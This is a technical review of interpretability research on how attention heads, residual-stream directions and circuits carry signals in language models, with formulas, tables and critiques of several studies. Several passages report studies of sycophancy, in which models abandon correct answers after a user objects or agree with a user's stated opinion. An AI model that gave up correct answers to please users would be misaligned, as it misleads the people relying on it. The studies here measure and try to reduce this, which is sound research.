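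To find a direction that predicts the switch, they recorded activations just before the model's second answer. For each question that led to both outcomes, they subtracted the average vector for holding firm from the average vector for switching, and averaged these differences over questions. They scored each question with a direction computed from the other questions. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a conversation where the model switches scores higher than one where it holds firm, so 0.5 is chance.

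Holding out whole questions can lower a direction's score substantially. In a pilot for the earlier study *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a direction scored 0.81 on the 52 conversations used to calculate it, but 0.53 on questions left out of the calculation.

| Model | Best stream layer | Best head | 95th percentile of shuffled maxima | Heads above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
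| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.678 | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.617 | 0.706 | 0.700 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 0.840 | 0.821 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.720 | 0.800 | 0.781 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.569 | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.655 | 0.650 | 0.655 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 6 |

Before correction, the best head beats the stream in seven of the eight models. Aamir and Bin Adil write that it does in all eight, but in their figures for Llama-3.2-3B the stream beats the best head. After correction, the heads that pass are mostly in the three models with the strongest signal in the stream. If summing had hidden a strong signal in the smaller models, their heads should have passed even though the stream didn't.

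Only Qwen2.5-3B fits that description, by a margin of 0.006. Its three heads are in layers 2, 29 and 35 of 36, and Aamir and Bin Adil interpret them as noise. This is reasonable, because a threshold with a 5% error rate gives at least one false pass in eight models about a third of the time.

The result is weaker evidence against mild dilution. If summing always weakened the signal by about the same factor, head and stream scores would still be correlated across models. The study also has no held-out estimate for its best heads, so the difference between 0.840 and 0.778 in Qwen2.5-7B could be real or an effect of picking the best of 784 heads.

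The rule that Aamir and Bin Adil fixed in advance also required a head to exceed the average of its own shuffled scores by two standard deviations. Under the full rule, only Qwen2.5-3B passes. They now recommend dropping this requirement because the shuffled scores of single heads vary so widely that the best head in Qwen2.5-7B would have needed a score of 0.924 to meet it.

Some heads may also pass because they detect the wording of the objection. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57% of heads in the first layer exceed their own thresholds, compared with 25% in the middle third of the model. First-layer heads have done too little processing to represent a coming change of answer, but they could detect wording. Wording helps predict the outcome in these data because the two outcomes for a question always followed different types of objection, and some types cause more switching than others. Shuffling the outcomes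 therefore can't remove this problem.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about heads in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to predict when a model would give up a correct answer, then shifted activations along the probes' directions to make the model keep its answer. In Llama-3.2-3B, where Aamir and Bin Adil found no head that passed, shifting the activations of selected heads cut the share of correct answers lost from 51.7% to 25.0%. Shifting the residual stream cut it only to 44.2%.

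But in Gemma-3-4B, a trained probe on the stream predicted the outcome with 99.6% accuracy, so the advantage of single heads was in changing the behaviour rather than in reading the outcome. The two studies used different prompts and read the activations at different positions, and Aamir and Bin Adil say their data can't settle the disagreement.

### Reading a component and measuring its effect

An analyst could read information from a head even if later layers don't use it and it contributes nothing to the output. Fidelity and AUROC don't sum over heads to a total for the model, so retained share doesn't apply to them.

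Robbani tested separately, by activation patching, whether the model uses the information. The main candidate was head 16 of layer 11, which has significant fidelity for all six attribute pairs. In the three pairs tested, replacing the head's output with its output for another group never moved the model's answers significantly toward that group's real opinions. For race and religion, the patch did worse than patching a random head in all 12 combinations of groups.

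Patching all 32 heads of layer 11 together worked better. For race and ideology, it produced 42% of the effect of replacing the whole identity in the prompt, and this result survived correction for multiple tests. This pair had one of the lowest fidelities, however. Age and party had the highest fidelity on split groups and a similar share of the effect (41%), but that result did not survive correction. The single head was easier to read than the stream, but only patching the whole layer had a reliable effect in the intended direction.

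These effects were small because the model hardly used the identity. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt changed the distance between predicted and real answers by about 0.004, while the average error was about 0.37. A patch to one layer could also miss information that several layers store. Fidelity also depends on the prompt. Robbani measured it without a survey question, and with questions included, the head's fidelity for religion and party fell from 0.60 to 0.23.

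A probe trained on the same head came 21% to 31% closer to the real survey answers than the model's own answers did, but most of this gain was unrelated to the groups. Averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question came even closer, with an error of 0.133 for age and party, compared with 0.211 for the probe. The probe could hardly rank the groups on individual questions, with correlations between −0.05 and +0.07.

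Aamir and Bin Adil tested whether the models use the capitulation direction by removing it from the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the share of correct answers lost from 17.8% to 13.0%, a drop of 4.8 percentage points. They found no effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the direction's score was above chance but only 0.632. But the 95% interval runs from −5.9 to +2.1 points, so it doesn't exclude a drop as large as the one in the 7B model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the interval of −2.0 to +4.8 does exclude a drop that large, even though the direction's score of 0.710 had passed their test.

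*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that what probes can read from heads more closely matches what the model uses. In prompts containing a user's stated opinion, probes could decode the opinion from a small set of early heads, and disabling those heads substantially reduced the model's agreement with the opinion. In Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion signal is spread over more heads, so a search for the single best head would miss much of it.

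## Splitting attention by head, source token and direction

The comparisons so far treat an attention head as one unit. But a head's contribution to a logit is a sum over the tokens the head reads, and the score that determines how much it reads from each token is a sum over pairs of directions in the residual stream. Researchers have split both sums into their terms, and have also separated heads that Anthropic's attribution graphs used to add together.

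### One head, two sources

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, split heads by source token to study how models recall facts. Their 106 prompts join a subject to one of ten relations, as in "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and their main model is Pythia-2.8B. Token $t$ contributes the following amount to the logit of $y$ through head $j$ of layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{DLA}_y(\ell,j,t)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\alpha_{\ell jt}\,\big(w_y\cdot W_{\ell j}\,v_{\ell jt}\big)$$

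These terms add up to the head's direct logit attribution, apart from a constant bias. Chughtai and colleagues sum them separately over the tokens of the subject and the tokens of the relation. Head 22.15 has these scores on the Michael Jordan prompt:

| Word | From "Michael Jordan" | From "plays the sport of" | Whole head |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
| games | about 0.27 | 1.082 | 1.354 |
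| sports | 0.344 | 0.990 | 1.340 |

The figure of 0.27 is what remains of the total after subtracting the relation's part, so it includes any small contribution from other tokens.

Both parts of the prompt raise "basketball", so nothing cancels in that word's score, but contributions do cancel in its lead over "games". The relation tokens favour "games" by 0.056 and the rest of the prompt favours "basketball" by 0.129, which leaves a total lead of 0.073 and a retained share of 0.39. Most of the head's output is a general push toward words about sport and play, and a smaller contribution from the name puts "basketball" first. Someone who saw only the total would think that the head had looked up Jordan's sport.

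Other heads draw mainly on one source. Chughtai and colleagues call a head a subject head for a given relation if the subject tokens contribute on average more than ten times as much to the right answer as the relation tokens. Relation heads have the reverse ratio. The remaining heads are mixed. Among the ten strongest heads on each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads.

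The cut-off of ten is somewhat arbitrary, but the types do behave differently. Subject heads promote the same attributes whatever the question is, so one of them still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is about which country Jordan is from. Relation heads promote many sports or many countries and hardly depend on the subject. Together, the two types explain why the model ranks "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third for "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of". Relation heads promote "Belgium" because it is a country, and subject heads promote "Paris" because it is linked to the Eiffel Tower.

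The importance of each group of heads varies with the question. On the sport prompts, removing the direct path to the logits raised the loss by 17% for the subject heads, 254% for the relation heads and 346% for the mixed heads. On prompts asking which country a landmark is in, removing the subject heads' direct path raised the loss by 250%.

Chughtai and colleagues also report that, over the whole dataset, subject heads contribute 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feed-forward blocks 30%. They left out several components that suppress the answer, so these percentages don't show how much the model's components cancel one another.

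### Where the information came from

A head can read information from a position other than the one where it originated. For example, if attention in earlier layers copies facts about Jordan onto the word "sport" and a later head reads them there, the formula attributes their effect to the relation rather than to Jordan.

To look for such copying, Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from the earlier relation tokens to the subject and checked how the right answer then ranked in the relation's contribution. The answer ranked lower in 11 of 18 combinations of head and prompt, higher in 3 and the same in 4. In one head, "Italy" fell from first to sixteenth on the Colosseum prompt. In head 22.15, "basketball" rose from second to first, so there is no sign that the relation's part of that score depended on copied facts about Jordan.

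The median drop was 2 places. The average was 167, but nearly all of that came from one combination in which the answer already ranked below 22,000th.

Copying seems to matter more in the larger Pythia-6.9B. Head 26.6 in that model attends to the relation and still favours the right sport for each athlete, but blocking attention from the relation to the subject removes this preference. Splitting by source token therefore shows which positions a head used, but in larger models and longer prompts it is a less reliable guide to which words supplied the information.

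### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph maps how a model produced one output. Its nodes are features, which are directions in the activations identified by a separately trained network. Each feature is active on only a few inputs. The graph's edges measure how much one feature contributed to another. Anthropic built its original graphs with attention weights fixed at their values from the real run, as DePass does. This makes the effect of one feature on another linear, so each edge is a sum over every route through the attention heads between the two features.

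Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, point out that these graphs don't show which heads carried an edge or why those heads attended where they did. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph correctly shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word. Adding more features to the graph wouldn't help, because the attention weights in it are constants.

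Separating the heads is difficult when several layers lie between two features, because the number of routes multiplies with each layer. With 12 heads and one direct route in each of 5 layers, there are $13^5$, or 371,293, possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training sparse autoencoders, networks that find features, on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The part of the edge that passes through attention is

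$$\sum_h a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^{\top}O_hV_h\,v_s\big)\,\alpha_h(p_s,p_t)$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions, $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's value and output matrices, and $\alpha_h$ is the attention that links the two positions. Each term is called a head loading. Head loadings have signs, so an edge can be close to zero even though two heads carry large opposite amounts. A drawback of the method is that edges through feed-forward blocks are no longer linear and may describe only the prompt at hand.

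### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

To explain why a head attends to a position, Kamath and colleagues split its attention score, the number that goes into the softmax. The score depends on the stream $r_q$ at the position that is reading (the query side) and the stream $r_k$ at the position being read (the key side). If $r_q=\sum_i a_i f_i$ and $r_k=\sum_j b_j g_j$, where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are activations and $f_i$ and $g_j$ are feature directions, then

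$$r_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,r_k=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\big(f_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,g_j\big)$$

Here $W_{QK}$ is the product of the head's query and key matrices. Each side also has a bias and an error term for whatever the features miss, and these enter the double sum like extra features. With 50 active features on each side, there are 2,500 feature pairs. The method lists pairs by size, which works well if a few dominate. An effect spread over hundreds of pairs would be diluted, and none of those pairs would reach the top of the list.

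An attention score can have more than one strong cause. When Haiku completes a second mention of "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", one contribution comes from "Mary" on the query side and "the token after Mary" on the key side. Another comes from features for names of aunts and uncles on both sides. The cross terms between the two are weak, so the head's attention to "Sue" has at least two independent causes.

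A complete list of pairs still explains only the score. The attention weight depends on how that score compares with the scores at other positions, so explaining the weight requires comparing positions, just as explaining a prediction requires comparing logits. Kamath and colleagues' method calculates the negative terms, but they acknowledge that it cannot automatically identify what kept a head from attending elsewhere.

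### Yellow and red bananas

Their clearest example is the prompt "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" Haiku answers "Yes", and it answers "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". In the graphs for these prompts, "Yes" depends on a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" depends on a feature for statements that don't fit together. Both features receive strong input from features on the word "banana", and the slight differences in these inputs between the prompts don't explain the opposite answers.

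The difference lies in the heads that carry the edge. One group, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, carries it for yellow, and another group, the discordance heads, carries it for red. The pairs of features show why:

| Query side and key side | Effect on the concordance heads' score | Effect on the discordance heads' score |
|---|---|---|
| yellow, banana | raises it | lowers it |
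| red, banana | lowers it | raises it |

The heads therefore seem to check directly whether the colour fits the fruit. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

To test the explanation, they took the yellow prompt and changed only the query-side input to these heads, weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed to "No". This is strong evidence for the finer split, because no one could have predicted the result from the original graph. The heads' weights also support the split. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tend to be positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads, and that result doesn't depend on the trained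 features.

The interventions also suggest that heads depend on each other. On the Aunt Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to stop it from repeating "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate, much like the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

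### Training a model to use fewer links

Instead of explaining dozens of heads on one edge, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrained models so that fewer heads would carry it. They gave every link between two positions a gate that is either open (1) or closed (0):

$$\text{output}=\Big[A\odot\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big)\Big]V,\qquad A_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\mathrm{sigmoid}(q_i\cdot k_j)\big)$$

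The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A closed gate removes a link completely, whereas a softmax always leaves some weight on it. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a target. GPT-2 small kept 0.22% of its links open, fewer than ten per head in a text of 64 tokens. Its loss was about 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original model. In OLMo-7B, a larger open model, 0.44% of the links stayed open.

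Draye and colleagues then built attribution graphs for both the sparse and dense versions of GPT-2. They measured how much of an edge a head mediates by blocking attribution through that head and subtracting what remained from the edge's total. They did the same for single key-query pairs, in which a head at one position reads from another position. For the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', five key-query pairs in the sparse model, each in a different head, mediate 80% of the absolute attribution on the edges from features for "large" to the word "small". Reaching the same share in the dense model takes more than forty heads.

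This example is more favourable than the average. Over ten graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs than the dense model to reach 90% of the absolute attribution. The 80% in this example also uses absolute values, so a head that works against an edge counts as much as one that supports it, and some of the dense model's forty heads may be cancelling each other out.

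The sparse model also doesn't show how the dense one works. When Draye and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching, only about 40% to 50% of the top heads were the same in both. For individual links, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. They consider this unsurprising because they aimed to reorganize the computation, not preserve it. The nearly unchanged loss shows that GPT-2 doesn't need such widely spread attention to predict text well, but the original model's other heads may still have contributed to its predictions. Sparse training reduces dilution by changing the model, whereas the other splits change only the description.

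### Directions within a head

Splitting a score by features requires a trained dictionary of features. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, use only the head's own weights. They apply singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms, to the query-key matrix $\Omega$ of each head in GPT-2 small:

$$\Omega=\sum_{k=1}^{64}\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}\qquad\text{so that}\qquad x_i^{\top}\Omega\,x_j=\sum_{k=1}^{64}\sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot x_i)(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

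The vectors $u_k$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and so are the vectors $v_k$. The singular values $\sigma_k$ are never negative. Each term multiplies how far the reading position's stream $x_i$ points along $u_k$ by how far the other position's stream $x_j$ points along $v_k$. (Franco and Crovella add one entry to each stream vector to include the head's biases.)

There are 64 terms because each head's queries and keys have 64 coordinates. Those coordinates are a poor choice of unit because multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and undoing the change in the keys changes the coordinates but leaves every score the same. The singular directions depend only on $\Omega$, so this change doesn't affect them.

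For a given pair of tokens, the method discards as noise the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. The remaining terms are all positive, and there are usually 20 or fewer, often only 2 or 3. Franco and Crovella conclude that attention scores are sparse in these directions.

This rule hides cancellation by design. If a score of 5 consists of +5, +4 and −4, the rule keeps only the +5, even if the +4 and the −4 have separate functions. It also makes almost any list look sparse, so the low counts are weak evidence of sparsity by themselves. If the 64 terms were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the rule would keep only about 4 of them when the total is one standard deviation above zero, and about 9 when it is two.

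The recurrence of the same terms is more convincing. Franco and Crovella ran 256 prompts of the indirect object identification task and looked at cases where a head gave more than half of its attention to one token. Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, used about the same six terms throughout. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mostly used a single term. Head 3.0 used a broad set, which makes sense because it detects repeated tokens and so has to compare whole tokens. The same terms would not keep recurring by chance, although the prompts come from only 15 templates, so some of the recurrence must reflect similar inputs. The method also kept few terms on 256 excerpts of ordinary text, but that check covered only the number of terms, not whether the same ones recurred.

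### Tracing signals between heads

The main use of the decomposition is to find which earlier heads influence a later one. If an earlier head writes the vector $o$ at the reading position, its contribution to the later head is

$$c=\sum_{k\in S}\sqrt{\sigma_k}\;u_k\cdot o$$

where $S$ is the set of terms that the rule kept. The same formula with $v_k$ covers what the head writes at the position being read. The signs in this sum need care. Reversing both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves the later head unchanged but flips the sign of one term in $c$, so an analyst has to fix the signs first or the terms may cancel for no meaningful reason.

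When Franco and Crovella used all 64 terms, many earlier heads appeared to contribute to the name movers 9.9 and 10.0. When they used only the selected terms, most of these contributions shrank and head 8.6 stood out. For one of the name movers, heads 7.3 and 7.9 did too. All three heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by path patching. This is dilution, because the relevant signal was present in the full sum but didn't stand out among the others.

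Agreement over the whole circuit was only moderate. After Franco and Crovella reduced their graph to its most frequent edges, 52% of the heads in the graph were also in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the graph contained 69% of that circuit's heads. The extra heads could be real members that the earlier study missed or errors in the trace.

Interventions provide better evidence. Franco and Crovella removed only the part of an earlier head's output that lies in the selected directions. For almost all the edges they tested, this lowered the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, and doubling the same part raised it. These edits usually changed the stream by less than 1% of its length. As a control, they changed an equal number of the later head's other singular directions.

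These interventions show that the selected directions, as a group, matter more than the rest, but they don't show that each direction is a separate unit. The interventions remove everything in the subspace that the selected directions span, so any other set of axes for that subspace would give exactly the same result.

### Circuits for single prompts

The terms a head uses depend on the prompt. The method needs only one run of the model to trace a prompt, so a circuit averaged over many prompts can be compared with the circuits for single prompts. In later work from 2026, Franco's group found that circuits traced prompt by prompt fall into families.

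Pooling prompts can hide such a family. The graph that Franco and Crovella published in 2024 combines all 256 prompts and omits edges that appear fewer than 65 times. If 60 of the prompts formed a family with its own edge, and that edge appeared once in each prompt, it would be missing from the graph. With 15 templates of roughly 17 prompts each, an edge that appears once per prompt has to occur in at least four templates to be included.

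Averaging an edge's strength over all prompts can also hide differences between families of prompts. It can dilute an edge that only one family uses, or cancel an edge whose sign differs between families. A circuit for the whole task could then describe none of the prompts well.

### Whether singular directions are the model's own units

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, examined when a head's singular directions match the features it responds to. Because nobody can observe the true features of a language model, they built a toy model with known features. The model stores 20 features in 10 dimensions, and they trained one attention head to attend whenever feature 0 is present on the query side and feature 1 on the key side.

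After training, feature 0 lined up with the first left singular vector, $u$, and feature 1 with the first right singular vector, $v$. The head had only one large singular value, so it used a single direction on each side for the task. A larger version had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect, and all 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors. In both versions, the features relevant to the head's task also moved to right angles with the other features. Singular vectors are always at right angles to each other, so several features can match them only if those features are nearly at right angles too.

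Franco and colleagues also prove when this should happen. Suppose the target score is 1 if feature $x_1$ is present on the query side and $y_1$ on the key side, and 0 otherwise. After training, the head's matrix has a single term, with

$$u\propto\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1,\qquad v\propto\Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1$$

where $\Sigma_X=\sum_i x_ix_i^{\top}$ is computed from all query-side features and $\Sigma_Y$ in the same way from the key-side features. If the features are spread equally in all directions, both matrices are multiples of the identity, and the singular vectors match the features exactly. If the overlap between features is small, they match approximately.

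A two-dimensional example shows what happens when the overlap is large. Let the query side have the features $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(0.8,0.6)$. Then

$$\Sigma_X=\begin{pmatrix}1.64&0.48\\0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_X^{-1}x_1=(1,\,-1.33)$$

The resulting singular vector is at 53 degrees to $x_1$ (a cosine of 0.6) and at right angles to $x_2$. It is the direction that best separates $x_1$ from $x_2$, which the head needs in order to ignore $x_2$. An analyst who took this vector for the feature itself would correctly identify what the head responds to but misunderstand how the model represents $x_1$.

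The result may not carry over to real models for two further reasons. First, the toy model has one head, and its features can adapt to that head. In GPT-2 small, 144 heads read the same kind of stream, and features that are at right angles for one head may overlap for another. Second, the larger toy experiment gave each pair a different target strength. If two pairs were equally strong, their singular values would be equal, and any rotation of the two singular vectors within their plane would give an equally valid decomposition.

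If features align with singular directions, a few terms should account for most of a head's attention score. Franco and colleagues report results consistent with this prediction in GPT-2 and Pythia. The evidence is indirect, because a few terms could also account for most of the score without alignment. It supports singular directions as units only to the extent that they need fewer terms than chance or another set of axes would. Singular directions are therefore a reasonable list of candidates that takes little compute to produce, but each candidate still needs its own intervention.

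### Features spread over several heads

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic report evidence in *Progress on Attention* that a head is often not a sensible unit to split into directions. They trained a replacement for an attention layer, called a multitoken transcoder, on an 18-layer transformer. Each of the transcoder's 100,000 features moves between positions with its own attention pattern, a weighted combination of the patterns of the layer's real heads.

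Jermyn and colleagues then trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. Duplicated heads can't explain the result, since a feature carried by two heads with identical patterns would work just as well with one. But the restricted version may be harder to train, and the researchers describe all these results as preliminary.

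Some features combined heads with opposite signs, so that they attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Jermyn and colleagues don't know what these features are for but suggest that they might detect changes from one token to the next. If so, the difference between the heads would carry the information, and neither head's score alone nor the sum of the two patterns would show it.

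Features may also extend over several layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together and compared it with separate autoencoders for each layer. The joint version needed about half as many active features for the same error. They consider this significant evidence for representations that span layers. A weaker explanation is that both layers read some of the same information from the residual stream, so one joint feature could represent it for both even if the layers don't work together. These layers also had the clearest induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, so they may have more in common than most.

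Chughtai and colleagues describe how such sharing could work, using two invented heads and three possible answers, A, B and C:

| Context | Head X | Head Y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is right | A + 2B − 2C | A − 2B + 2C | 2A |
| B is right | A + 2B − 2C | inactive | A + 2B − 2C |
| C is right | inactive | A − 2B + 2C | A − 2B + 2C |

Together, the two heads get all three answers right. In the first context, each head alone would favour a wrong answer, but their sum is right because their contributions to B and C cancel completely. An analyst who studied head X alone on those prompts would conclude that it promotes B, although the pair promotes only A.

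Chughtai and colleagues suggest that negative name movers might exist for a similar reason and belong in one unit with the name movers they oppose. They looked for this kind of sharing in factual recall, but the models relied too little on passing relation information to the final token for the theory to hold there. Copy suppression already explains much of what the negative heads do, treating them as separate heads with their own function. The shared-unit account would need evidence that the name movers alone make errors that the negative heads correct.

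## Token positions in automatically discovered circuits

Franco and Crovella's traces keep token positions separate, because every signal runs from one token to another. Most automatic methods for finding a circuit, the set of components and connections that carries out a task, instead give each connection a single score for the whole prompt. That score is the sum of the connection's effects at all token positions, so positive and negative effects can cancel before the connections are ranked.

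### One score per connection

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and an edge links each node to every later node that reads what it wrote to the residual stream. Their method, edge attribution patching, applies attribution patching to these edges and needs no extra runs. It estimates how much the output metric $M$ would change if the edge from node $u$ to node $v$ carried its value from the corrupted prompt:

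$$g(u\to v)=\sum_t \big(z^{*}_{u,t}-z_{u,t}\big)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial\,\mathrm{in}_{v,t}}$$

Here $z_{u,t}$ and $z^{*}_{u,t}$ are what $u$ writes at token position $t$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, respectively, and $\mathrm{in}_{v,t}$ is the input of $v$ at that position. Each term is a dot product over coordinates, and the usual version sums these terms over positions. Syed and colleagues take the absolute value of this sum, average it over prompt pairs and keep the edges with the highest averages.

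The metric can't be the KL divergence from the model's original output. That divergence is at its minimum of zero on the clean prompt, so its gradient there is zero and every edge would score zero.

Syed and colleagues tested how well the method recovered circuits that other researchers had mapped for three tasks. On two of them, it did better than ACDC, an older method that removes edges one at a time and measures the effect. It did better even though its scores only loosely matched the measured effects of patching the edges (R² was 0.27 on one task).

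Using a single score per edge for all token positions keeps the graph small and avoids having to align positions across prompts. The fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in the next, so averaging the scores at position 5 over prompts would mix scores for unrelated words. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes summing over positions as a common workaround. Some earlier automatic methods could treat positions separately, but researchers had tried them only on narrow or highly uniform sets of prompts.

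### Two errors from summing over positions

Haklay and colleagues use invented scores at two positions to illustrate the problem. They give two separate examples, one with edges A to C and the other with edges D to F.

| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −100 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| C | −10 | 12 | 2 | 22 | 12 |
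| D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| F | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Edge A has by far the largest effects in the first example, but the signed sum ranks it last because those effects cancel. In the second example, nothing cancels. Edge D has the strongest single effect, but both sums rank it last because E and F have moderate effects at two positions.

To find out how often this happens in a real model, Haklay and colleagues scored the edges of GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. They ranked the edges by three rules, where $g_{x,t}$ is an edge's score at position $t$ of prompt $x$:

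$$\sum_x\Big|\sum_t g_{x,t}\Big|\qquad\qquad \sum_x\sum_t |g_{x,t}|\qquad\qquad \sum_x\max_t |g_{x,t}|$$

The first rule is the usual one, the second sums absolute values over positions, and the third uses only the strongest position in each prompt. The table gives the share of one rule's top edges that is missing from the other's. The controls are the average differences when the same rule ranks edges on different subsets of the data.

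| Top edges compared | Signed sum against absolute sum | Control | Absolute sum against maximum | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

The order of the edges changes too. For the top 1%, the rank correlation between the signed and absolute sums is 0.760, compared with 0.985 in the control. The correlation between the absolute sum and the maximum is 0.772, compared with 0.984 in the control.

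The first comparison isolates cancellation, because the signed and absolute rankings can differ only when an edge's scores have opposite signs at different positions in a prompt. The second comparison does not involve signs. The absolute sum exceeds the maximum by more when an edge's effect is spread over more positions, so these two rankings differ because of edges with small effects at many positions. Haklay and colleagues call this overestimation.

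The 17.1% shows that cancellation affects which edges are chosen, but neither comparison measures the share of magnitude that remains after cancellation. If every edge lost half its magnitude, the ranking wouldn't change, whereas a slight loss could reorder edges with nearly equal scores.

It also doesn't show that the signed sum is wrong. If effects add up, patching edge A at both positions leaves the output unchanged, as the signed sum of 0 implies. A circuit without positions must keep A everywhere or drop it everywhere, and dropping it doesn't change the output on this prompt. A circuit that drops A is an incomplete description of how the model works, but it is no less faithful to the output. The separate scores are needed when a circuit can keep an edge at one position and drop it at another, because dropping only one copy of A would shift the metric by 100.

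Whether E is overrated also depends on the purpose. E has a larger total effect than D, so it is the better choice if an edge counts as one however many positions it covers. If each copy counts separately, D contributes 2 with one edge and E contributes 3 with two, so D is the better first choice.

### Scoring connections between positions

Keeping the terms of the edge formula separate gives a score for each position, but only where both nodes are at the same position. A circuit with positions also needs edges for the links that attention heads make between positions. Haklay and colleagues' method, position-aware edge attribution patching, gives a head at position $t$ three edges to each position $t'$ that it can read:

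1. For the value edge, replace the value vector at $t'$ with its corrupted version and leave the attention weights alone.
2. For the key edge, replace the key vector at $t'$ and recalculate the softmax.
3. For the query edge, replace the query at $t$ only in the attention score for $t'$, and recalculate the softmax.

The edge's score is the dot product of the resulting change in the head's output and the gradient of $M$ with respect to that output. The method calculates this change exactly and uses the gradient only to approximate its effect on $M$.

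Suppose a head has attention scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three positions, which give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Full attention to position 1 would add 1 to the metric, full attention to position 2 would subtract 1, and position 3 has no effect. With these weights, the head contributes 0.42 to the metric. If patching the key at position 1 lowers its attention score from 2 to 0, the weights become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, and the head contributes −0.36. The key edge gets a score of −0.78, of which −0.45 comes from attending less to position 1 and −0.33 from attending more to position 2.

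This score is assigned to position 1 but includes what the head reads from other positions. If position 2 also added 1 to the metric, its two parts would be −0.45 and +0.33, and the edge would score only −0.12. So even a score for one head and one pair of positions can hide cancellation.

The full graph has about 590,000 edges on average for GPT-2 small on the names task, and about 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B. Haklay and colleagues build the circuit backward from the output at the last token, because just picking the edges with the highest scores could leave disconnected pieces. At each step they add the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit. Once the circuit reaches the chosen size, they delete nodes with no path back to the input.

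### Schemas for prompts of different length

Combining scores from several prompts still requires matching their token positions. Haklay and colleagues do this with a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that cover every token of every prompt. In prompts about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both fill the span for the event, even if they have different numbers of tokens.

The method scores edges between individual tokens first. It then adds up all the scores that belong to the same pair of spans and averages the totals over the set of prompts $D$:

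$$g_S(e)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\sum_{e'\in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

Here $e$ is an edge between two spans, and $f_x(e)$ is the set of token-level edges that $e$ represents in prompt $x$. To test a circuit on a prompt, the method expands each span-level edge back into all its token-level edges.

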